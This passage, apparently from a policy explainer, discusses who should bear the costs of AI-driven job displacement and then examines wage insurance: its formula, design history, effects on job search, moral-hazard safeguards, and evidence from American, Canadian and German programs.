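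A recovery rate of 30% looks low. Jacobson and colleagues' estimates imply that long-tenured workers recover about 80%, which would reduce the tax from $30 to about $9. The recovery rate could be lower if AI left many people without a job.

The basic model also leaves out spending by the firms' owners, which would replace some of the lost sales. More seriously, it counts the firms' lost revenue as a loss but leaves out what buyers save from lower prices. Firms in the model produce the same amount however much they automate, so prices fall when people spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in a version where AI raises output and each dollar buys more. Some of what the model treats as waste may therefore be a transfer from firms to their customers.

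They wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the scale needed for the trap to occur. The evidence for the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs. They also warn that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move it abroad.

Similar models lead to different policies. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where firms either keep teams of specialists who work with AI or let AI replace much of the team. The region can settle into either pattern. If it settles into automation, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams can be enough to bring the teams back. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models automation that raises or lowers consumption depending on productivity, retraining and who owns the gains. It places the US economy near the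 line between the two outcomes, which makes a permanent automation tax hard to justify by its effect on consumption alone.

### AI companies

When a business replaces a translator with AI, the translator loses income and the AI company gains revenue, so it can seem only fair for the AI company to compensate the translator. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes proposals along these lines from several American politicians. Senator Mark Kelly would have technology firms contribute to a fund whose purposes include supporting workers. Senator Bernie Sanders would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock.

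Gaining at somebody else's expense does not usually create a debt, however. A supermarket that wins customers from a corner shop owes the shopkeeper nothing. Writers, artists and programmers have a stronger claim if an AI company used their work to train the system that now competes with them, but a payroll clerk whose work was never in the training data does not have that claim. Employers also gain by saving on wages, and their customers may get lower prices.

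AI companies may pass the cost of a levy on to others. Suppose they sell a certain amount of usage for $10 and a government adds a $2 levy. If customers can easily switch to an untaxed foreign model, the companies have to keep their price near $10 and absorb most of the levy. If every supplier pays the levy and customers have no good alternative, the price rises toward $12. Faivre and Cen note that consumers, business customers and smaller firms could end up paying. They do not estimate how much AI companies would pass on, and there seems to be no direct measurement yet.

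In Banerjee and Wang's model, when AI usage costs more, service firms raise their prices in proportion, because the cheap competitors who limit those prices buy the same AI. The higher cost does not change whether firms keep a team or automate. If real markets worked this way, the firms' clients would pay for a levy on AI usage, and the levy would save no jobs.

A usage levy could also discourage AI that helps workers. It would charge an accountant who uses AI to serve more clients just as much as a firm that uses AI to replace its accountants. AI Frontiers' guest commentary proposes insurance contributions that rise with a company's use of AI, but concedes that they could delay adoption, especially by small businesses. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that such a tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive.

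A tax on unusually high profits would do less to discourage useful adoption of AI, since a company that owes a share of its profits still wants customers. It would raise little from a company that spends everything it earns, and digital businesses are good at moving profits to low-tax countries. Dynan and colleagues also discuss giving the government shares in companies. This is harder to avoid than a tax because companies usually avoid taxes to pay their shareholders more, and the government would be one of those shareholders. If only AI companies had to hand over shares, the government would need to define an AI company, which Dynan and colleagues call a "daunting challenge".

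The right time for a levy is also uncertain. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarizes work by the economist Thümmel, who concludes that governments should subsidize automation while it is new and tax it once it is cheaper and inequality has grown.

Governments could also reduce the tax advantages that machines have over workers. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that the US taxes the return on new business equipment at about 6%, and they calculate that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ. Taxing labor and equipment more equally would give firms less reason to automate just to save tax, and nobody would have to decide which software counts as AI. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to replace that money.

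### Taxpayers

A government can carry risks that would bankrupt an insurer because it can tax people whose jobs AI has not affected and borrow against taxes due decades later. Suppose AI displaces three million American workers, and each loses $220,000 over the rest of a career, as in Jacobson and colleagues' estimate. Covering half of that loss would cost $330 billion. If the whole US labor force of about 170 million people paid in one year, each would owe about $1,940. Spread over 30 years, the charge would be about $65 a year each, before interest.

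Government borrowing shifts part of the cost to people who are now children or not yet born. This could be fair, because AI may make them much richer. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth while about three million people at a time are out of work because of it. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than currently projected by 49% of GDP.

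Even with that improvement, debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%, instead of the projected 175%. Most of the improvement also comes from assuming that public spending grows more slowly than the economy, which voters may not accept.

The government would be less able to pay if AI moved income from wages to capital, because the US taxes capital more lightly. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the gain in productivity growth doubles, but all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They assume the government would collect 15% of this income, compared with about 26% of the top fifth's income overall. Debt falls by 49% of GDP, the same as with the smaller productivity gain, even though the economy grows far more. If most of the gains go to capital, a program that relies on wage taxes would make workers pay for one another's losses, while the people who gained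 most would contribute little.

LaLonde gives two further reasons for using public money. Almost everyone benefits from cheaper and better products when workers move to more productive jobs, while a few people bear very large losses. Governments also cause some displacement themselves, for example by signing trade deals. The second reason applies less directly to AI, although the tax advantages for machines are also government policy.

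LaLonde also argues that insured workers would be less inclined to oppose changes that benefit most people. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a discouraging precedent because, by his own account, it did little to make trade deals easier to pass, which he blames partly on small budgets.

Public insurance can encourage layoffs, because employers have less reason to keep or retrain workers if they know taxpayers will support those they lay off. Blanchard and Tirole therefore recommend designing benefits and layoff taxes together.

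It is harder to be fair to people who lose their jobs for other reasons. If taxpayers helped only workers displaced by AI, a designer replaced by software would get support, but a furniture maker whose factory closed because of imports would not. LaLonde criticized Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for helping people who lost jobs to trade while often leaving out those who lost them to technology. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly objects to a new special program: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

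Covering all displaced workers would remove that inequality, at a higher cost, but another would remain. If a designer's pay fell from $80,000 to $40,000, wage insurance would compensate the designer but not a cashier who had always earned $40,000, even though the cashier's taxes would help fund it.

Dynan and colleagues suggest funding wage insurance through a tax on people in work, so that it operates as social insurance. If the tax were a fixed percentage of wages, the designer would have paid twice as much as the cashier before losing the job. LaLonde estimated in 2007 that a limited two-year plan would cost $2 to $3 per worker a month. Charging this as a flat fee would be less fair than a percentage tax, because low-paid workers would pay as much as everyone else to insure against a fall in pay that they are unlikely to suffer.

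## How wage insurance works and how it changes job search

Whoever pays for it, wage insurance follows a simple formula. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) write a worker's income in the new job as:

income = w + s × (w₀ − w)

Here w₀ is the old wage, w is the new one, and s is the subsidy rate, the share of the gap that the insurance pays. The formula applies only if the new job pays less than the old one, and only for a limited time, usually two years.

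At a subsidy rate of 50%, the 45-year-old who moves from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 job would receive half of the $20,000 difference, for a total income of $70,000 a year. If the new job paid $40,000, the insurance would add $20,000, for a total of $60,000. The payments stop after two years.

A two-year plan mostly helps workers through the initial drop in income. For the $60,000 job, the payments would total $20,000, or 5% of the $400,000 in earnings the worker would lose over 20 years. LaLonde finds about the same share for a 40-year-old whose pay drops from $40,000 to $30,000, and calculates that even four years of payments would offset only about 12% of that worker's loss.

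### Where the design came from

The earliest wage insurance proposal that Hyman and colleagues found was made in 1984 by the economist Robert Lawrence and colleagues. Lawrence and Robert Litan published another in 1986. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, credits a 1993 book by Martin Baily, Gary Burtless and Litan with the version that most later plans resemble. That version pays people who find full-time work half the difference between their old and new wages for two years.

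Much of the early interest in wage insurance came from supporters of free trade. In 1997 Congress declined to give the president "fast-track" authority, which speeds trade deals through Congress without amendments. Kletzer and Litan (2001), in *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety*, argued that no president would win further trade liberalization without first doing more for people who lost their jobs. Their plan would have covered full-time workers displaced for any reason from a job they had held for at least two years.

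Congress chose a narrower program, adding a pilot for older workers to Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002 and a permanent version, Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), in 2009. RTAA paid half the gap between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 in total over two years, to trade-displaced workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. The 45-year-old with the $60,000 offer would not have qualified because of their age, their new salary and the fact that trade did not cause their job loss.

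The most radical plan, in Kling's (2006) *Fundamental restructuring of unemployment insurance*, would have replaced ordinary unemployment benefits with personal accounts that workers could draw on and borrow against, and spent two thirds of the money on wage insurance. Kling estimated that this would cut the share of laid-off workers who suffer very large wage drops from 14% to 7%. Vroman (2007), in *Strengthening Unemployment Insurance*, objected that the short-term unemployed would pay for displaced workers' losses, when the people who gain from economic change could pay instead.

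### Why insured workers accept lower offers

Economists usually analyze wage insurance with a job-search model that goes back to John McCall in 1970. An unemployed worker receives wage offers from time to time and must accept each one or keep looking. The reservation wage is the lowest offer worth accepting.

Suppose the worker who lost the $80,000 job can take an offer today or wait six months on unemployment benefits of $20,000. After the wait, the worker gets one last offer, equally likely to pay $50,000 or $70,000. The worker looks two years ahead, and the insurance pays half the gap between the old and new salaries during that time.

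| Two-year income | Without wage insurance | With wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Take a $50,000 job today | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Wait for the last offer (average) | $110,000 | $125,000 |
| Reservation wage | $55,000 | $45,000 |

The uninsured worker refuses the $50,000 job, but the insured worker takes it because waiting would now mean losing six months of insurance payments as well as six months of pay. The insured worker also gains less by holding out for $70,000. Insurance raises total income to $65,000 in the lower-paid job and $75,000 in the higher-paid one, so the difference between them is $10,000 instead of $20,000.

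Hyman and colleagues' basic model has the same logic, with no last offer and a subsidy that never ends. The reservation wage r is the wage at which the two sides of this equation are equal:

y(r) − b + c(e) = e × β × G

The left side is the cost of refusing the offer for one more period. The worker gives up the job's income including the subsidy, y(r), and bears the cost of searching, c(e), but receives the unemployment benefit, b. The right side is the expected gain from searching further, which is the chance of getting an offer, e, times the average gain from an offer better than r, G, discounted by β because it comes later. Wage insurance raises the left side for any wage below the old one and lowers the right side, so the worker accepts a lower wage.

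The two-year example exaggerates the effect. If the worker expected to stay at the chosen wage for 20 years, the same arithmetic would give a reservation wage of $59,500 without insurance and about $59,200 with it, because two years of subsidy are small relative to 20 years of pay. Most people are probably somewhere in between, since savings run out and workers may later leave the first job they take. When Hyman and colleagues gave the subsidy a realistic time limit and fitted the model to RTAA, insurance lowered pay in the new job by only $31 to $61 a quarter but still shortened the time out of work by roughly six to eight weeks.

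### Why they search harder

Workers also choose how hard to search. In the model, they add effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain from the offers it would bring, or c′(e) = β × G. Insurance raises G, the expected gain from getting an offer, so workers search harder. It narrows the gap between good and bad offers, which would lower G if the reservation wage stayed the same, but the reservation wage falls by enough to more than offset this.

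LaLonde illustrates the same point with a 40-year-old who used to earn $40,000. Unemployment benefits replace half of that salary, so taking a $30,000 job raises the worker's income by only about $4.80 per hour worked. Wage insurance increases that gain to $7.20.

The effect is largest where long unemployment reduces wage offers, which can happen because employers see a long gap as a bad sign or because skills fade. As offers fall, an uninsured worker has less to gain from a job and tends to search less. Wage insurance counters this by paying more when wages are lower. If the typical offer falls from $60,000 to $54,000, the insured worker's income falls by only $3,000.

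In Hyman and colleagues' main simulation, typical wage offers fall by about 2.4% for every quarter out of work. When they removed that decline, the insurance's effect on the length of unemployment was about 40% smaller. The decline can also hide the drop in the reservation wage, because a worker who is less choosy but finds a job three months sooner draws from a better set of offers and may end up with the same pay. Demand for a skill that AI is replacing may also fall month by month for everyone who has it, which would give those workers another reason to find a job quickly.

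Wage insurance can also lengthen job search, an effect the model leaves out because its workers care only about expected income. In *Statement of Jeffrey R. Kling*, written for a congressional committee, Kling (2007) imagines a worker who earned $42,000, can take a $30,000 job at any time, and needs $30,000 this year to pay the mortgage. Without insurance, the worker has to take that job at once. With it, they can search for two months, then earn $25,000 in the remaining ten and collect $5,000 of insurance. Kling still expected wage insurance to shorten unemployment slightly overall.

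### Moral hazard, and the rules against it

Wage insurance makes it cheaper to choose an easier job. If a worker prefers a relaxed $50,000 job to a stressful $60,000 one, the choice costs $10,000 a year without insurance and $5,000 with it. Parsons gives the extreme case of someone who volunteers for a cause they love, accepts a token wage, and collects half of their old salary.

Partial coverage is the main protection against workers settling for lower pay. LaLonde notes that if insurance covered the whole gap, a worker would have no reason to look for a better job unless it paid more than the old one. At 50% coverage, the worker still keeps half of every raise. The time limit also helps, because from the third year on, a worker who took the easier job loses the full $10,000.

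A worker could also cut hours. At the $60,000 job's hourly rate, half-time work pays $30,000. Insurance based on annual earnings would add half of the $50,000 gap, for an income of $55,000. Going full time would double the worker's hours but raise income by only $15,000.

Minimum-hours rules prevent this. A Canadian trial in the 1990s paid only people who worked at least 32 hours a week, according to *Labor market insurance policies in the XXI century* (Boeri and Cahuc, 2022). A German program that ran from 2003 to 2011 adjusted the old wage instead. It compared a half-time worker's new pay with half of the old salary, so in this example the gap would be $10,000 and the payment $5,000. Kling's 2006 plan would have insured the hourly wage, which has much the same effect.

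The third danger is that worker and employer agree to understate pay. If the payslip shows $50,000 and the employer provides another $10,000 in a different way, the insurance pays $15,000 instead of $10,000, and the two can share the extra $5,000. Kling thought this unlikely in large firms because they would need two pay rates for the same work, colleagues would notice, and an auditor could easily find it. A small firm with no pay scale would be harder to check. Under RTAA, workers claimed the subsidy without their employer's involvement, so an employer would have known about it only if the worker mentioned it.

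Shifting pay into benefits has a similar effect and is legal. Kling describes a worker who used to earn $70,000 and would be equally happy with a new job paying $70,000 or one paying $60,000 plus health insurance worth $10,000. Wage insurance adds $5,000 to the second offer and nothing to the first. Counting benefits as part of both old and new pay would remove most of this incentive but require more paperwork.

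Caps limit how much anyone can gain from these tactics, but a badly designed cap creates new ones. Kling commented on a draft bill that would pay up to $10,000 a year, but nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $100,000. Someone who had earned $120,000 would get $10,000 at a new salary of $100,000 and nothing at $101,000. He suggested insuring old wages only up to $110,000, so that payments would shrink gradually as the new wage rose. He also wanted a monthly cap, because under an annual one, someone whose salary fell from $220,000 to $100,000 could stay out of work for ten months and still collect the full $10,000.

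A two-year limit on payments can discourage delay if it starts at the layoff, because a worker who takes six months to find a job then gets only 18 months of payments. RTAA was more lenient and started the two years when the worker took a new job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Parsons doubts that this detail matters much, because rewards for finding work quickly had little effect in earlier experiments.

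### How much of the gap to cover

Each of these rules also takes protection away from honest claimants. The standard way to weigh the two is the Baily-Chetty condition, which Raj Chetty developed from earlier work by the same Martin Baily who later co-wrote the 1993 proposal. It says to raise cover until the value of an extra dollar in keeping up people's spending equals what that dollar costs through changed behavior. In its simplest approximate form:

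γ × (Δc / c) = ε

The fraction Δc / c is the proportion by which consumption falls after the loss, and γ measures how strongly people dislike such a fall. The term ε is the extra public cost that each additional dollar of benefit creates by changing people's behavior.

Suppose γ is 2 and the worker's spending falls as much as income does. Without insurance, spending falls 25%, so an extra dollar is worth about 50% more to the displaced worker than to the taxpayer who provides it. If insurance covers half the lost income, spending falls 12.5% and the extra dollar is worth about 25% more. Covering half is then the right amount if changes in workers' behavior add 25 cents to the cost of the next dollar of benefits. If they add only 10 cents, the government should cover more. Full coverage is too much if behavior adds any cost, because when spending doesn't fall, an extra dollar is worth no more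 to the worker than to the taxpayer.

Baily and Chetty's framework was designed for unemployment benefits, and Boeri and Cahuc note that it treats people as either fully employed or fully unemployed. For wage insurance, ε must be broadened to include lower wages, shorter hours and misreported pay. Insurance that gets people back to work sooner also saves unemployment benefits and brings in taxes. If these gains exceed the losses, as Hyman and colleagues calculate they did in the United States, ε is negative and more cover costs less than its face value.

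### How it differs from other payments

Several other payments go to people who lose a job, and they reward different choices.

| Payment | When it arrives | What sets the amount | If the new job pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | After starting a lower-paid job | The gap between old and new wages | Payment rises |
| Unemployment insurance | While out of work | The old wage | Payment has already ended |
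| Reemployment bonus | After returning to work quickly | A fixed sum | No change |
| Partial unemployment benefits | While working a little and looking for more | Full benefit, less part of earnings | Payment usually rises |
| Severance pay | At the layoff | The old wage and years of service | No change |

A reemployment bonus encourages workers to find a job quickly without favoring lower-paid jobs. With a $5,000 bonus, a $50,000 offer and a $60,000 offer are still $10,000 apart. But a worker who finds another $80,000 job, and so has lost almost nothing, gets the same bonus. LaLonde calls it "an exceedingly blunt form of insurance" and reports that bonuses did little to speed the return to work. Their size may be part of the reason. Hyman and colleagues note that the bonuses governments tried were about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment.

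Partial unemployment benefits are the easiest to confuse with wage insurance, because both top up low earnings. But people on partial benefits are still officially unemployed and are supposed to be looking for fuller work, while wage insurance also covers permanent, full-time jobs. In Germany, for example, a claimant can earn €165 before unemployment benefits start to fall. The danger is that people stay on partial benefits instead of moving to fuller work. Boeri and Cahuc describe experiments in France and Denmark in which researchers told job seekers about these benefits. More of them took small jobs while claiming, and fewer left unemployment.

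### Fixed payments or actual losses

Parsons argues that a fixed severance payment gives workers no reason to accept a lower wage. It also gives them no reason to cut their hours or understate their pay. At two weeks' pay per year of service, an employee with 15 years of service and an $80,000 salary would get about $46,000, more than twice what the two-year wage insurance plan pays.

His other argument for a fixed sum is that actual losses are hard to identify, because wages move for many reasons. Among young American men in 1981 and 1982, 34% of those laid off took a real pay cut of at least 10%, but so did 29% of those who quit and 19% of those who stayed in the same job. Ten years after a layoff, nobody can say how much of a worker's low wage is due to the layoff. Insurers who cover actual losses therefore have to stop paying early, even though lasting losses do the most harm.

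However, fixed payments match individual losses poorly. An employee who finds another $80,000 job gets the same $46,000 as one whose new job pays $40,000. Severance also creates moral hazard for employers, because a firm that has to fund large payments may keep people it no longer needs. Parsons therefore has reservations about fixed payments. He regards cover for actual losses as the theoretical ideal, thinks its problems may be overstated, and wants governments to run more trials.

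Parsons would like to see a trial of insurance that reverses the usual plan, paying nothing at first and then covering losses in, say, years three to six. Workers would have a stronger reason to look for good pay while they waited, and the money would go to those whose wages had not recovered. For the $60,000 worker, that would mean $40,000 instead of $20,000. Some families could not get through two years without help, so he suggests using unemployment insurance to limit the largest early losses.

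### The worry about poor jobs

A union may see what economists call a lower reservation wage as pressure to take a bad job. LaLonde recalls critics dismissing wage insurance as "burial insurance". The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American workers' rights group, testified against it in 2007, partly because it saw little sense in paying jobless people to accept lower wages and partly because it worried about the effect on unemployment insurance. By 2016, NELP had softened its position. In *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?*, it accepted that wage insurance would help some people, but doubted that it should come first when only 27 of every 100 jobless workers were getting unemployment benefits.

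Boeri and Cahuc share the concern about job quality, because people might stay in a poor job for as long as the subsidy lasts and put off training or looking for something better. They suggest combining the payments with training and job counseling. They question whether it is fair to insure high wages that came partly from luck, since equally able people can earn very different amounts depending on which firm first hired them.

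Wage insurance could in theory encourage displaced workers to accept lower-paid jobs, but many do so without it. Kling cites survey data showing that a quarter of people permanently laid off in 2002 took a pay cut of at least 25%. He adds that some job seekers hold out for their old wage long after employers have stopped offering it, and that a longer search can leave them with worse offers. For them, taking a lower wage early may be the better choice. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that RTAA pushed people into lower-paid work.

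Wage insurance may take jobs from people who don't have it. A simulation by Carl Davidson and Stephen Woodbury, which Kling discusses, found that a two-year plan would shorten displaced workers' unemployment by nearly two weeks, but that other job seekers could lose almost as many jobs as the insured workers gained. Kling replies that this result depends on assuming a fixed number of jobs, and that employers should create more when workers search harder. This argument is weaker in occupations where AI has led firms to cut back on hiring, so a subsidized 50-year-old there could take an opening that a 23-year-old needed.

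## What wage insurance did in the United States, Canada and Germany

At least three countries have tried wage insurance, with mixed results. In the United States, it seems to have brought older workers back into jobs about three months sooner and saved the government money. A Canadian trial with a more generous subsidy had a small effect and a net cost. In Germany, few people used the insurance, and researchers found little clear effect on employment.

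### The American rules

RTAA, the American program for workers aged 50 and over who were displaced by trade, covered half of the fall in pay for up to two years. Until 2011, it paid at most $12,000 in total, to workers earning no more than $55,000 a year in their new jobs. These limits then fell to $10,000 and $50,000. Under the lower limits, a worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year and reached the $10,000 cap at the end of the two years.

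States calculated the gap between old and new wages from hourly pay, leaving out overtime, bonuses and severance. The new job had to be full-time and with a different firm, though workers in approved training needed only 20 hours a week.

The 2002 pilot required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks of losing the old one and to choose between wage insurance and TAA's package of training and extended unemployment benefits. Few people received payments, partly because many had never heard of the program. The 2009 version dropped the deadline and let people move to wage insurance after a period on extended benefits. By 2021 it had paid more than 30,000 people an average of about $5,600 each.

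### Comparing workers on either side of 50

People who collected wage insurance differed from those who did not, if only because they had to find a lower-paid job first. Hyman and colleagues therefore compared workers by their age when they lost their jobs. A 50-year-old could claim wage insurance immediately, while a slightly younger colleague from the same plant could not. Both could get TAA's training and extended benefits. If employment jumps at exactly age 50, the cause is probably a rule that changes at that age.

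Wage insurance was not the only such rule. American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers studied a second group, whose layoffs the Department of Labor had refused to certify as trade-related. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, but the same disability rules applied to them. The effect of wage insurance is then:

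effect = (jump at 50 in the certified group) − (jump at 50 in the denied group)

Two years after the layoff, workers just over 50 in the certified group had an employment rate 8.8 percentage points higher than those just under 50. In the denied group, the rate was 7.7 points lower for those just over 50. The estimated effect is the difference between these two gaps, 16.5 points.

The data covered 76,500 workers, 28,000 of them in the certified group, from about 1,000 firms. The researchers left out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, because those workers became eligible partway through their job search. They focused on layoffs where they expected many workers to use the insurance, which made up about half of all certified cases.

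They measured the effect of being eligible, whether or not a worker collected a payment. Insurance can lead someone to search harder and find a job that pays too much to qualify for payments, and counting only recipients would miss that person.

| Outcome | Workers just too young | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| First period out of work | 5.9 quarters | 1.0 quarter shorter |
| Total time out of work over four years | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters less |
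| Earnings over four years | $68,630 | $18,260 more |
| Ever found a new job | 80% | No clear change |
| Earnings in first full quarter back at work | $7,929 | No clear change |
| Changed industry within three years | 63% | No clear change |

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared by the end of the fourth year. The $18,260 in extra earnings does not include the insurance payments. About two thirds of it came from more time employed, and the rest came from higher pay, mostly in the fourth year.

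The researchers found no sign that insured workers settled for worse jobs. Their new employers were about as large and as old as those of uninsured workers, and insured workers did not change employers more often. The estimate for starting pay is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from 11% lower pay to 20% higher. The evidence on the type of employer is stronger, and rules out a move to firms whose typical pay was more than 3% lower.

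Supporters of wage insurance had also hoped it would help people move from declining industries to growing ones. Most displaced workers changed industries, but those with insurance were no more likely to do so than those without it.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Much of the $18,260 depends on the denied group. In a chart that Hyman and colleagues published with a summary of the study, certified workers just over 50 ended up about $10,000 ahead of those just under 50. In the denied group, the older workers ended up about $14,000 behind. (The researchers estimated the combined effect separately, so these two figures do not add up to it exactly.)

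Subtracting the denied group's result is right only if the disability rules would have affected both groups equally. They might not have, because certified workers could draw TAA's extended benefits instead of seeking disability benefits. The researchers checked this by looking at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules stay the same. At that age, employment in the certified group fell by about as much as it had at 50 in the denied group, which suggests the comparison is reasonable.

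The effect is also surprisingly large given how few people received payments. About half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did so received wage insurance. Roughly one eligible worker in eight therefore received it, though the share was probably higher in the layoffs the researchers concentrated on. If only those workers had changed their behavior, each would have had to spend ten fewer quarters out of work to produce the effect, but the average ineligible worker spent seven quarters out of work in total. Either the estimate is too high, or many people who never collected a payment also searched harder or accepted a job sooner.

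Given the statistical margin of error, the first period out of work could have been anywhere from about 3 to 23 weeks shorter. That range includes the six to eight weeks that the researchers' job-search model predicts.

An earlier study by largely the same team, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), had less favorable results. It followed 2,030 TAA participants in Virginia and compared those who lost their jobs at 50 to 54 with those who lost them at 45 to 49. For about three years the older group was more likely to be employed, but after that it earned the same or slightly less. A good reason for the difference, given in the later study, is that earnings after a layoff fall with age, so comparing five-year age groups can hide a jump in earnings at 50.

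### Why the program paid for itself

The budget calculation counts what the government spent and saved for each eligible worker, including those who never claimed.

| Per eligible worker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| **Total cost** | **$3,119** |
| Unemployment benefits saved (1.26 quarters × $5,031) | about $6,330 |
| Taxes on the extra earnings | about $4,490 |
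| **Total saved** | **$10,818** |

The government therefore had a net gain of about $7,700. The tax figure in the table is the published total minus the benefits saved. It is consistent with a tax rate of about 27%, which combines income tax with the worker's share of payroll tax. Using the formula printed in the paper, which includes only income tax, would reduce the total saving to roughly $9,600.

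Some of the assumptions are cautious. The $2,970 is the average payment of $5,600 multiplied by the 53% of workers who knew about the program, which assumes that all of them collected it. The calculation also leaves out any savings on training and disability benefits, and any taxes paid after the fourth year. With these costs, the program would break even if its true effects were only 29% as large as estimated.

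The saving on unemployment benefits is less certain. The calculation assumes that every extra quarter in work saved a full quarter of benefits. But ordinary benefits usually last 26 weeks, and only people in training could get TAA's extension, so some workers would have been receiving nothing by then. The extra taxes would cover the program's cost even if it saved no benefits. But if eligible workers gained only the $10,000 found in the certified group alone, the extra taxes would bring in about $2,500, and the government would need to save something on benefits to break even.

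The calculation also assumes that insured workers did not take jobs from other people and that employers did not cut pay. Both assumptions are plausible for RTAA, since fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible and employers generally did not know who they were. In a larger program, employers might offer lower pay, knowing the government would make up part of the difference, as Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) points out.

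Economists often compare policies by their marginal value of public funds, which is what recipients would pay for a policy divided by its net cost to the government. Most estimates for unemployment insurance fall between 0.4 and 1. In their estimate for RTAA, Hyman and colleagues valued each extra dollar of earnings at 60 cents, because work takes up time, and subtracted the unemployment benefits that workers gave up. They found that the average eligible worker gained about $4,600 after tax and that the government saved money. Economists call the marginal value of public funds "infinite" when a policy does both.

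### Canada's randomized trial

Canada tested wage insurance in five cities in the mid-1990s. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) reports that 8,144 people enrolled, all of whom had permanently lost jobs after at least three years of continuous employment. Researchers chose half of them at random and offered to pay 75% of the gap between their old and new earnings, up to C$250 a week.

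To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Full-time meant at least 30 hours a week according to Voyer, or 32 according to Boeri and Cahuc. Payments ended two years after workers were offered the insurance, so each week of searching meant one less week of possible payments.

Six in ten people offered the payments did not find a job in time. About three in ten qualified, and two in ten collected payments, which averaged C$8,705. When the two years ended, 44% of recipients were still receiving them.

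The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the offer, the people who received it were earning 4.6% less than the control group, perhaps because a few had taken lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have. They spent almost exactly as long on unemployment benefits as the control group, so the government saved nothing on benefits to offset its wage insurance payments.

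Over those 15 months the trial cost the government C$1,340 for each person who got the offer, but left that person only C$569 better off. Most of the remaining C$770 or so made up for lower earnings. The 75% rate may partly explain the lower earnings, since a worker who found a better-paid job kept only a quarter of the extra pay until their pay reached the old wage.

In focus groups, workers said the offer had made them willing to consider entry-level jobs but had not made them search harder or start sooner. Most were already anxious to get back to work. Greenwood (2000) adds that the trial also included people who repeatedly claimed unemployment benefits, and that the offer had no effect on how much they worked.

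Voyer concludes that governments should not expect this kind of program to speed up reemployment much or reduce spending on benefits. It could still be a good way to compensate people who bear an unusually large share of the cost of economic change.

### A more successful Canadian subsidy

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, also from the 1990s, did much better with a different group. It topped up the earnings of single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year and then found full-time work within the next year. For up to three years, it paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed target. Wage insurance instead measures the gap from each worker's old wage.

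Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project raised employment and earnings. Hyman and colleagues describe it as self-financing, while Greenwood says only that it may have added little to net government spending. Social Programs That Work's *Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project* notes that nobody knows whether such large effects would occur in the United States today.

The difference between the two groups probably explains much of the contrast. Few long-term welfare recipients would have found full-time jobs without the offer, so most of the money could change what people did, whereas many displaced workers would have gone back to work anyway.

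A later version of the Self-Sufficiency Project added other support, and more people took up the offer. Voyer similarly suggests combining wage insurance with job-search training, because people who have spent many years in one job haven't had recent practice looking for another.

Job-search training may be worthwhile even without a subsidy. *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers* (De Groot and van der Klaauw, 2026) covered about 50,000 people in the Netherlands. A program that taught job seekers to look for work through people they knew cost €470 per participant and reduced benefit payments by about €715.

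### Germany's Entgeltsicherung

From 2003 to 2011, Germany offered wage insurance to unemployed people aged 50 and over. The program, called Entgeltsicherung, covered half the drop in take-home pay in the first year and 30% in the second. If a single worker's gross pay fell from €4,000 to €3,500 a month, take-home pay fell by €223, and the insurance paid €111 a month in the first year.

Workers had to apply before starting the new job and have at least 120 days of unemployment benefits left. The new job had to pay the union rate or, where no union agreement applied, the usual local wage. Fewer than 10,000 people had used the program by 2006. Early evaluations found minimal effects, which they attributed to the need for advance approval and to job centers doing little to promote the program.

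Every eligible worker had a legal right to the insurance, so researchers could not withhold it from a control group. *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) instead tested the effect of telling people about it. In October 2011, the researchers sent a brochure to 2,600 randomly chosen unemployed men aged 50 to 64 and compared them with about 20,000 who did not receive one. The program closed at the end of that year, so the men had only three months to find a job and apply.

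The brochure increased awareness of the program by about 20 percentage points. Its other effects depended on age:

| Age | Used the insurance | Found a job by end of 2011 | Found a job by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | +2 points | −5 points | No clear change |
| 55–59 | +3 points | No clear change | +4 points |
| 60–64 | No change | No change | No clear change |

The youngest men also earned about €1,600 less over 15 months. The researchers conclude that the extra payments to this group were a pure windfall, because they went to people who would have taken jobs anyway. They think the brochure may also have made these men choosier about jobs.

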